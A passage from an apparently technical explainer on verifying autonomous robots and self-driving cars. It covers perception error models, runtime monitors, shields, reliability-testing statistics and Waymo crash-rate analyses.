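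Suppose the robot's recogniser misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, and the robot brakes too late only if the recogniser misses the obstacle in five frames in a row. The average miss rate is the same under all four assumptions below.

| Assumption about the misses | Probability that five given frames are all misses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Steam in 2% of encounters, with half the frames missed independently; no misses otherwise | 0.0006 |
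| After one miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9 | 0.0066 |
| Fully correlated | 10⁻² |

The first and last answers differ by a factor of a hundred million. Independence between frames is a poor assumption here. The camera takes ten frames a second, so the robot moves only ten centimetres between frames, and whatever hid the obstacle in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

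*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environmental condition and combines each one with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion to form a Markov chain. The chain contains an error state that the system can never leave, like the Unsafe state in the robot's three-state model, and a model checker can compute the probability of reaching it. For the robot, this would give the second row of the table if the two conditions were steam and no steam. Misses may still be related within one condition, for example if a thick patch of steam hangs in front of a trolley, so the designer may have to divide the conditions further.

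The measured error rates are uncertain as well. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace single probabilities with intervals and build a provably conservative closed-loop model. If the miss rate in steam could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for the robot would be 0.02 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.0016. They tested the method on automatic braking in a driving simulator, using an artificial detector and YOLO11, a widely used object detector. The tests show that the method can handle a modern detector, but a simulator may not reproduce the errors a real camera causes.

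### Guarantees from data

All these proofs need a model of the system. If nobody has an accurate one, engineers can try to derive a guarantee directly from recorded behaviour. Samari and colleagues survey a few hundred articles on such methods and distinguish three sources of the guarantee: statistics, limits on how fast a quantity can change, and known structure.

A statistical guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − β, the probability of a violation is at most ε". Suppose the developer records N independent patrols and none of them violates the requirement. If the true probability of a violation were greater than ε, the chance of such a clean record would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The developer therefore needs

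(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this takes 688 patrols. Here ε limits how often the robot will violate the requirement in future, and β limits how often an unlucky sample would mislead a developer who uses this method.

The calculation assumes that the policy was fixed before the patrols. If the developer trains 1,000 policies and uses the same data to pick one with no violations, any of the 1,000 could be a bad policy that showed no violations by chance. The condition becomes 1,000(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which requires 1,375 recordings of each policy. Methods that learn a controller or a certificate from data need a similar correction, because they also choose the result that fits the data.

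The guarantee assumes that the recordings are independent and come from the same distribution as future patrols. Recording ten frames a second for an hour gives 36,000 images but far fewer independent samples. A change in distribution is worse, because more recordings of the old conditions do not help. If the developer records only in summer and steam fills the corridors in winter, the guarantee covers only summer patrols.

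A weaker guarantee still holds if the change is limited. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common as it was during recording, the probability of a violation can rise at most tenfold, from 1% to 10%. This limit applies only if the recordings included steam with some minimum frequency, so there is no such limit if the corridors were always clear in summer.

A developer who knows a limit on how fast a quantity can change does not need a distribution. Suppose a change of one centimetre in the robot's starting position changes its smallest distance from a wall by at most two centimetres. The developer tests starting points ten centimetres apart along a line, so every other point on the line is within five centimetres of a tested one. If the robot keeps more than ten centimetres from the wall in each test, it cannot hit the wall from any point in between. But the number of tests grows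 quickly as more quantities vary. Six quantities with 20 values each would require 64 million tests. The limit of two centimetres must also be correct, and an estimate from the same tests could miss a sudden change between two points.

Known structure can reduce the number of tests. If the robot always stops closer to an obstacle when it starts faster, one test at top speed covers every lower speed in otherwise identical conditions. A learned controller may not have this property, so somebody has to prove it before relying on the single test.

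### When the system keeps learning

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. In the tiny network above, the score y = 1 − p − q was always at least 0.4. Suppose further training changes it to y = 1 − 1.3p − q. At x = 1 the score is now 0.35, and the requirement fails. Similarly, retraining the inspection robot's recogniser on smeared images may improve its performance with a dirty lens but make it worse at recognising trolleys.

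The most direct remedy is to verify every new version. This is practical for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. In the organisers' source data for the six classifiers trained to be provably robust, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases reached a 1,000-second limit without an answer. Those cases alone took over 800 hours of computing time, so verifying every version could take too long for a robot that learns overnight.

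A proof can also cover a range of weights in advance. The tiny network meets its requirement as long as neither p nor q has a weight above 1.2, so an update within that range needs no new proof. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can already analyse networks whose weights vary within limits. Proofs of this kind would help only with small updates, because wider ranges make the bounds looser and eventually useless.

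In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards is too brittle for systems whose tasks and surroundings keep changing. He proposes a research agenda in which a system would learn a model of its surroundings and verify its policy against that model throughout training. The paper reports no new experiments.

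One part of the agenda builds on an existing method called safe policy improvement. The system keeps every model that is consistent with its data, and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in all of them. Suppose three models of the plant are plausible:

| | Success of old policy | Success of new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Model 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
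| Model 3 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The robot would keep the old policy, because the new one is worse in model 3. If more data ruled out model 3, it could switch. Delgrange reports that the method works when a system learns from stored data and has few enough states to list, but needs a lot of data and does not scale to general problems. Recent theorems extend the guarantee to neural networks, but have not yet led to practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions. Filters called shields can block unsafe actions during learning, but many need an accurate model of the hazards in advance.

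Some requirements are also hard to learn. As with □working, a system with a constant collision risk can satisfy "never collide" only if that risk is zero, and no realistic amount of data can distinguish a risk of zero from one in a billion per hour. In general, learning from requirements in ordinary temporal logic is intractable, and Delgrange recommends logics that give less weight to distant events. With these logics, a learner can come close to the best policy with high probability from a finite amount of data. These requirements are weaker, though, because a collision in ten years counts for less than one tomorrow.

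The chance of wrongly accepting an update also grows with the number of updates. If each update has a 1% chance of passing its check by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 updates is 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the developer could allow each update only a 0.01% chance, which requires more data for every check.

A stricter check would not help if all the plausible models were wrong in the same way. In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met a forklift there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data, but measuring how reliable a learned model is in places the robot has seldom visited remains an open problem.

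## How is a specification checked and enforced while the system runs?

In runtime verification, engineers attach a runtime monitor to the working system instead of analysing a model in advance. The monitor reads the trace, the sequence of events so far, and reports whether it satisfies the specification. Checking at runtime can catch problems that the model missed. For example, if the model is wrong about a shortcut, a robot that takes it can still detect a forklift there and stop.

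A monitor checks only one execution, so it avoids the enormous number of states that limits model checkers, but it cannot find faults that this execution does not trigger. The two approaches can support each other. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), a proof about a simulated rover relied on an assumption about its environment, and a monitor checked during each run whether the assumption held.

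### From a formula to a verdict

Take the formula waiting U doorOpen, which requires the robot to wait until a door opens. Software can turn it into a monitor as follows:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite trajectories that satisfy it. Do the same for its negation.
2. In both automata, delete every state from which no continuation would be accepted.
3. After each event, update the set of states that each automaton could be in.
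4. If the formula's automaton has no states left, report "false". If the negation's automaton has none left, report "true". Otherwise, report "undecided".

While the robot waits at the shut door, the verdict is undecided. It becomes true when the door opens, or false if the robot drives away first. Both verdicts are final because they hold for every possible continuation of the run.

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) divides the verdict "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". These verdicts can still change, but they become final if the system shuts down, since no more events can follow.

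On a run that never ends, some formulas allow only one final verdict and others allow none.

| Requirement | Formula (times in hours) | Can be confirmed | Can be refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep 2 m away | □(d ≥ 2) | No | Yes |
| Eventually reach the dock | ◇docked | Yes | No |
| Reach the dock within an hour | ◇[0,1] docked | Yes | Yes |
| Return to the dock again and again | □◇docked | No | No |
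| Never go more than a day without docking | □◇[0,24] docked | No | Yes |

Even after a year of keeping its distance, the robot could come too close tomorrow, and after a year without docking, it could still dock. No finite trace can confirm or refute □◇docked, which requires the robot to dock infinitely often, because the formula's truth depends only on the infinite future. Theorists call a formula monitorable if, after every finite trace, some continuation would produce a final verdict. By this definition □◇docked is not monitorable, and the usual remedy is to add a deadline.

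### Rules about the past

A monitor has data only about the past, so it is often convenient to write its rules about the past. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a logic of this kind for systems that contain neural networks. The logic leaves out the values inside a network and represents each output as an event with data, such as an object's type, its position in the image and the network's confidence. It is first-order, so its formulas can refer to "every object" or "some time".

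The main operator of past-time temporal logic is "since". The formula φ S ψ holds now if ψ held now or earlier and φ has held at every moment after that. Equivalently, φ S ψ is true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. A monitor therefore needs to store only one bit, the formula's previous value, instead of the whole trace. If the formula refers to many objects, the monitor needs a bit for each one, so its memory use can grow.

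One of their examples concerns a car and a stop sign. Slightly simplified, it requires at every moment that

∀t₁ ((time(t₁) ∧ ¬stopped) → ¬∃t₂ ∃p (¬stopped S (stopSign(p) ∧ time(t₂) ∧ p ≥ 0.9 ∧ t₁ − t₂ > 0.3))).

Here time(t) means that the clock reads t seconds, and p is the network's confidence that it has seen a stop sign. The formula gives the car 0.3 seconds to stop after it identifies a sign. The accompanying English explanation instead requires that a moving car has not identified a sign in the last 0.3 seconds, so the car would break the rule as soon as it identified one. Neither version is practical, because even stopping in 0.3 seconds would require a car travelling at 10 m/s to brake at more than three times the acceleration of gravity.

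Another formula allows an object detector at most one miss in any X frames, by requiring the X − 1 frames before a miss to be correct. In this logic, any statement about the previous frame is false at the first frame, so with X = 10, a single miss in any of the first nine frames violates the formula, which was presumably not intended.

Bensalem and colleagues restrict the logic to safety properties, partly because a deadline can often replace "eventually". But some of their requirements need information that a monitor on the road does not have. For example, one requires the detector to report every real pedestrian within a certain range at close to their true position. A simulator can supply the true positions, but a car in traffic has data only on the pedestrians it has detected.

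### Blocking a command

A monitor can also intervene. In many robots, programs exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS). The ROSMonitoring tool intercepts these messages and passes them to a separate program, the oracle, which checks them against the formula. The tool can work offline, from recorded messages, or online, where it holds each message until the oracle returns a verdict.

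*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the ROSMonitoring tool to long tasks such as driving to a destination. The right intervention depends on how far the task has progressed. The monitor can reject a destination request before the robot's navigation program accepts it, but after that it has to request a cancellation. Blocking the progress reports would not stop the robot and would only hide its movement from the program that requested it.

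In a demonstration on a simulated mobile robot with an arm, the extended monitor allowed the robot to drive only with its arm in a safe position, and rejected new arm movements while it was driving. This required no changes to the navigation or arm software. Timing tests ran each configuration five times with the monitor and five times without it. For one pair of programs and results of a fixed size, the added delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. Larger results and more pairs of programs increased the delay further. The tests ran tasks one after another, so they did not measure how long simultaneous tasks would wait for the single shared connection to the oracle.

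### A trusted controller takes over

Cancelling a task may be too slow for a robot that is about to hit something. A common design therefore pairs a complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can. The complex controller operates until the system nears a limit, then the simple one takes over.

The limit has to leave the simple controller enough room. Suppose the inspection robot's planner issues a command every 0.1 seconds, and the simple controller only brakes. Let v′ be the highest speed the robot could reach before the next command. The planner may keep control if the distance to the nearest stationary obstacle is greater than

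0.1v′ + 1.5v′².

At one metre per second this distance is 1.6 metres, and at 0.3 metres per second it is about 17 centimetres, so the robot can still approach a gauge slowly. Whatever the planner commands next, the robot will still be able to brake in time one step later. By induction, it never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof assumes correct distance readings and working brakes, but nothing about the planner's decisions.

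In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a system of this kind for the nuclear inspection robot. An ordinary navigation system drives the robot, and a separate safety program must stop it immediately on detecting an obstacle within five centimetres. The safety program consists of explicit beliefs and plans, so the researchers could check it with the model checker AJPF. They also verified its connection to the navigation system and tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

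A moving robot always needs some distance to stop. The invented inspection robot's brakes could stop it within five centimetres only at speeds below 0.18 metres per second. In the simulated prototype, the two subsystems also use the same flat scan, which a program computes from a three-dimensional laser image. If the program left out an overhanging pipe, neither subsystem would detect it.

A takeover can also happen in stages. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a scenario in which a simple supervising controller for a nuclear inspection robot has three modes. Normally the robot patrols. In "caution" mode it patrols the same route more slowly, and in "emergency retrieval" mode it stops until somebody recovers it.

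### Computing a shield

Instead of taking over, a shield blocks individual unsafe actions and leaves the planner free to choose among the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to systems that learn by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Software computes the shield from a safety property and a model of what each action can lead to:

1. Start with the set W of all states that do not violate the property.
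2. Remove from W every state in which each available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, allow only those actions whose possible results are all in W.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares towards a wall at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step it first keeps its speed or changes it by one, and then moves at the resulting speed. A state is a pair (g, v), where g is the number of free squares ahead and v is the speed. A collision makes g negative.

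The first round removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), because the robot would hit the wall in the next step even if it braked. It keeps (2, 3), because braking leads to (0, 2) without a collision. The second round removes (2, 3), because (0, 2) is no longer in W. The third round removes nothing. The robot therefore needs at least one free square at speed 2 and at least three at speed 3.

If the robot has five free squares and a speed of 2, accelerating would lead to (2, 3), so the shield blocks it. A filter that checked only for a collision in the next step would allow the move, and the robot would then hit the wall however hard it braked. With six free squares, accelerating leads to (3, 3), and the shield allows it.

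The model must include every possible effect of each action and every way the surroundings might respond, but it needs neither probabilities nor knowledge of the planner. If a trolley ahead might roll away or stay, the shield must assume that it stays. The guarantee fails if the model omits a possible effect. For example, if the robot lost one unit of speed only on every second braking step on a wet floor, it could travel nine squares from top speed before stopping, and three free squares would not be enough.

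The number of states limits the method too. If a plant floor has 100 by 100 squares, the robot has 20 combinations of speed and direction, and one worker could be on any square, there are two billion states. The shield also enforces only a safety property, so the robot may stand still forever if the planner keeps proposing an action that the shield blocks.

### Catching a spent rocket motor

The study by Farrell and colleagues used both proof and monitoring on a system meant to remove debris from orbit. A spacecraft with a camera and a robotic arm finds a good place to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, grasps it there and pulls it closer. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a retrospective on the work, development was almost complete when verification began.

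The team wrote 20 requirements in FRET's restricted English. Two covered the whole task, one for grasping the motor at the best point and one for not colliding with it, and the other 18 made these more specific. The team also split one part of the program into a component that filtered the camera's data and one that chose the grasp, so that the requirements had clear components to refer to.

For five requirements, the team used Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure and an automatic prover checks that the code meets those conditions. The team proved that the filter's output is never empty or larger than its input, and that the chosen grasp is the best-scoring candidate. These proofs apply to a Dafny model of the program. The real program was written in Python and used library functions that the team had to replace with simplified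 versions in the model.

Some of the proofs also establish less than they seem to. One filter removes points that are too far away. To prove that some points always remain, the team made the model return the original points whenever the filter would have removed them all, so the output is never empty but may consist entirely of background. Another requirement is for "several candidate grasping points", but its formal version only requires the number of candidates to be at least zero, which is true even if there are none.

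The team built monitors for eight requirements and ran them offline on log files from a simulator and from a physical test bed with two robot arms. Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. Two of these, the camera's distance and the motionless target, were part of the set-up, and people judged the third, the arm's path, by watching it.

In simulation, the system met all the monitored requirements. On the test bed, the monitors detected two violations. The arm was supposed to pull the motor 0.3 to 0.5 metres, but its safety mode enforced a shorter pull. The gripper was supposed to apply 180 newtons, its maximum force, but did not always reach it. Based on similar cases and experiments, the team changed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and 100 to 180 newtons, which the test bed then met. The monitors had exposed unrealistic requirements, but a later pass is weaker evidence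 when engineers have adjusted the requirement to fit the hardware.

To test the monitors, the team reduced the gripping force to 40 newtons. The motor slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. The test covered a single, large fault. The log shows that the gripper lost the motor right after the bad force reading, so even an online monitor might have had little time to react.

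### People among the robots

ARIAC is a simulated factory competition organised by the US standards institute NIST. In 2020, a team could get the highest score even if its robot hit a simulated worker. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, added a monitor based on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people. It sets the minimum distance as

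d_min = k_H(t₁ + t₂) + k_R t₁ + B + δ,

where k_H and k_R are the speeds of the person and the robot, t₁ is the time needed to detect the person and signal a stop, t₂ is the time the robot then takes to stop, B is its stopping distance, and δ is a safety margin. The monitor used t₁ = 1 second, t₂ = 1.5 seconds, B = 0 and δ = 2.6 metres. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at one, the minimum is 7.6 metres.

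No message in the competition's software contained these speeds or distances, so the researchers wrote a program that read them from the simulator and published them 100 times a second. In a real factory, the system would have to estimate them from sensor data.

In the 2023 competition described in *Effects of the Human Presence among Robots* (Becker, Downs and colleagues, 2024), if the overhead robot came too close to the worker, its team lost points and the robot was disabled for 15 seconds. The simulator also instantly moved the worker to a safe place, which a monitor in a real plant cannot do because it can act only on the robot.

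### Hidden, late and missing warnings

A monitor can miss a violation that its sensors do not detect. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), a simulated rover must give a warning when it finds a cut in a nuclear waste barrel. If a monitor received only the rover's own detections, it could check whether each one led to a warning, but not whether the rover had missed a cut. The inspection robot's dirty lens causes the same problem.

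A correct warning may also come too late. If a worker walks towards the inspection robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot starts braking from full speed when the distance falls below two metres, they meet after 0.8 seconds, while the robot is still moving at about 0.7 metres per second. The ISO formula gives a minimum distance of about 6.6 metres, assuming 0.1 seconds for detection, three seconds for braking and no safety margin. A monitor that triggered braking at that distance would prevent this collision but would cause many more false stops.

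The monitor can also fail, because it depends on sensors, a computer and a connection. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that a monitor is often easier to verify than the system it watches, because it is simpler. Suppose the planner creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails to stop the robot in one such situation in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. If one dangerous situation in ten comes from a laser fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting the danger, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 9,200 hours.

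A broken monitor may go unnoticed for months, because it produces no warnings, just like a working monitor that has found no violation. Engineers can test it regularly with a deliberate violation, as the debris team did with the weak grip. They also have to decide what the robot should do if no verdict arrives. The inspection robot can stop after a fraction of a second without a verdict, but a drone in flight needs a second controller that can land it without the monitor.

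## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

The calculation for the inspection robot's monitor used figures such as one missed danger in 100. Engineers can measure these figures only by running the system, and the rarer the failure, the longer they have to run it.

### Counting patrols without a failure

Suppose the plant requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 1,000 patrols. Let p be the true probability of a dangerous failure on a patrol. The formula used earlier for guarantees from recorded patrols applies here too, again assuming that patrols are independent and that p stays the same. If a robot with p = 0.001 may complete a test of n patrols without a dangerous failure at most one time in twenty, then

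(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 patrols without a dangerous failure. At one patrol an hour, day and night, the test takes about 125 days. For small p, the required number of patrols is about 3/p, so reducing p by a factor of ten makes the test ten times as long.

Engineers call this 95% confidence, but the figure describes only the test. The chance that a robot that passes is reliable also depends on how likely it was to be reliable beforehand.

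A good robot can fail the test. With its first detector, the inspection robot has one dangerous failure in 10,000 working hours, which is ten times better than required, but it has only a 74% chance of passing. A longer test of about 4,740 patrols that allows one failure gives the same confidence, and the robot would have a 92% chance of passing it. The developer has to choose between the two tests before testing starts. Someone who restarts the count after every failure, without changing the robot, will eventually record 2,995 clean patrols even if the robot is unreliable.

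### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this reasoning to systems such as flight control. Requirements for these systems have typically set the probability of failure at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, of failure-free operation on a single copy. Ten thousand copies running at once would need 34 years. The paper's example is stricter, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission. A system that only just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure.

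Butler and Finelli point out that the length of the test depends on how often the system receives inputs, since software fails only when an input triggers a fault. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second. If a system received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could in theory reach the same standard in 16 days. In practice, systems that receive inputs infrequently usually take longer to compute each answer, and testers also have to check whether the answer is right.

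One shortcut developers have tried is to repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from 0 to about 0.01. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found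 far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

No practical amount of testing can confirm that very reliable versions fail independently, either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. If they failed independently, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer, but a century of testing would probably reveal none in either case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

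### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to miles instead of patrols. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive ln 0.05/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same claim about injuries would require 3.9 million miles without one.

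These are minimum distances, because they allow no failures. Suppose the cars were 20% safer than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

Even these distances depend on the assumption that the human benchmark is known and fixed. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that police records omit many injuries. They also treat each death as a separate event, but one crash can kill several people, so the deaths provide weaker evidence than the same number of separate events would.

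### What prior evidence can add

Unlike the test of 2,995 patrols, Bayesian inference takes account of what the developers already know, for example that a model checker has ruled out certain wrong decisions. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of p, and then gives more weight to the values that better explain the test results. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, 2,994 clean patrols give a 95% probability that p is below 0.001, almost exactly the earlier answer. But this prior also assigns a 50% probability to the robot failing on more than half its patrols, which nobody at the plant believes. A more optimistic prior would shorten the test, but its exact shape would be hard to defend.

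Conservative Bayesian inference requires the developer to commit to only one statement: with probability θ, p is at most ε. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim that p ≤ b. For a record without failures, that prior has two parts:

- It puts probability θ at exactly ε, because a smaller p would explain the clean record better.
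- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a robot that misses the requirement is most likely to pass.

After n clean patrols, the probability that p ≤ b is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The table gives the number of clean patrols needed to raise this probability to 95% for b = 0.001.

| Prior statement | Clean patrols needed |
|---|---|
| 90% probability that p ≤ 0.0001 | 830 |
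| 90% probability that p ≤ 0.0005 | 1,494 |
| 90% probability that p ≤ 0.001 | No number is enough |
| 50% probability that p ≤ 0.0001 | 3,270 |

In the first row, the prior evidence shortens the test by more than two thirds. In the third row, testing adds nothing, because the least favourable prior puts the good robots at 0.001 and the bad ones just above it, and no test can tell them apart. The fourth row needs more patrols than the original test, because the method has to allow for an even chance that the robot only just misses the requirement.

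The result is conservative only if the prior statement is true. Suppose the engineers claim 90% for the first row, but only half of the robots developed in the same way are that good. After 830 clean patrols the guaranteed probability is then 68%, not 95%. Nobody can measure θ for a single robot, so its value has to be judged from proofs, reviews and the record of similar systems. The method also does not make it practical to show that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even with a 90% prior probability that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰, this would take about 95,000 years of testing.

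### Which situations did the test contain?

So far, p has been a single number. It is really an average over situations, so it depends on how often each one occurs. An operational profile lists the situations in a system's operating conditions and gives the probability of each. For the inspection robot, it might look like this:

| Situation | Share of test patrols | Share after a schedule change | Dangerous failures per patrol |
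|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridors | 90% | 81% | 0.0002 |
| A few workers | 9% | 9% | 0.002 |
| Shift change | 1% | 10% | 0.02 |

Multiplying each share by its failure probability and adding the results gives p = 0.00056 during the test and 0.0023 afterwards. The robot met the requirement during the test but no longer does, although it has not changed. The test could not have revealed much about this risk, because only about 30 of its 2,995 patrols took place at a shift change. Thirty patrols without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability at shift changes is below 9.5%.

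A new city changes the profile of a self-driving car in the same way. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Miles driven in Phoenix are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the car will be in San Francisco, and nobody knows beforehand how the car's own failure rate will change.

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of failure-free patrols to zero. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives an update every month. It covers about 17 million miles between updates. If there are no deaths in that distance, this shows only that the fleet's fatality rate is below 17 per 100 million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate. Developers can carry older evidence forward if they can argue that the update did not affect the behaviour concerned, but they need evidence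 for that argument too.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take a similar view in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They treat an update as a repair whose effect engineers must check, and say that evidence stays valid only while the operating conditions do not materially change. They also recommend concentrating tests on the conditions that reveal most about severe failures, since random testing may rarely reach those conditions. For the robot, this means testing mostly at shift changes and then weighting the results by the profile.

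### What 479 disengagements can show

Companies that test self-driving cars in California report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them, recorded by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The data are too old to describe today's cars, but they show how easily a trend can be misread.

The number of events means little without the distance driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the fewest per mile. The model therefore multiplies each company's monthly mileage x by a rate that may rise or fall over time:

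expected events in month t = x · exp(α + βt).

If β is negative, the company's disengagements per mile fell over time. For Waymo, β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, or roughly 40% over two years. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might shift the estimate, was 0.011. This puts β 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require to call a trend statistically significant.

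That standard error is valid only if the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real counts are often overdispersed, meaning they vary more than this. If disengagements always occurred in pairs, for instance, the variance would be twice the mean, and 224 events would contain only as much information as 112 independent ones. Pan and colleagues estimated the ratio of variance to mean from the data. For Waymo it was 2.03, so they multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which gives 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero.

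| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Slope β | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

With the correction, Waymo's data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall over two years to a rise of more than 25%, so they do not show that Waymo failed to improve. Cruise and Pony AI improved by this measure, but the table is not a safety ranking, because the companies may have driven on different kinds of road.

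The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't show what caused the extra variation, which could be clusters of bad months, a different mix of routes or new cars in the fleet. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because they depend partly on a person's decision to take over, and a car can behave dangerously without anyone intervening. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

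### Robotaxi crash rates

Crashes bear more directly on the safety attribute, and one company, Waymo, has now driven far enough to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation would apply only if the miles were free of deaths and the software had stayed the same. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

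Waymo compares the number of crashes its vehicles are in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes against an expected 1,024, and 3 serious ones against an expected 58. Although three is a small count, the reduction in serious crashes is still between 85% and 99% with 95% confidence if we treat the benchmark as exact. The reduction in injury crashes is larger at intersections, where Waymo counts 15 against an expected 404, than in front-to-rear collisions, where it counts 88 against an expected 169.

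Waymo carried out this analysis itself. Its crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the selection. The benchmark requires more judgement. Waymo starts with police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excludes freeways, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also assumes that human drivers leave 32% unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

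The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo and human crash rates in July 2026, covering about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

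The institute had to decide which minor incidents in the federal reports an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and it chose 22% of 736. If its reviewers had counted twice as many of Waymo's incidents, the overall reduction would have been 37% instead of 68%. The analysis was independent except that it relied on mileage from Waymo. Other companies do not have to publish comparable mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their rates.

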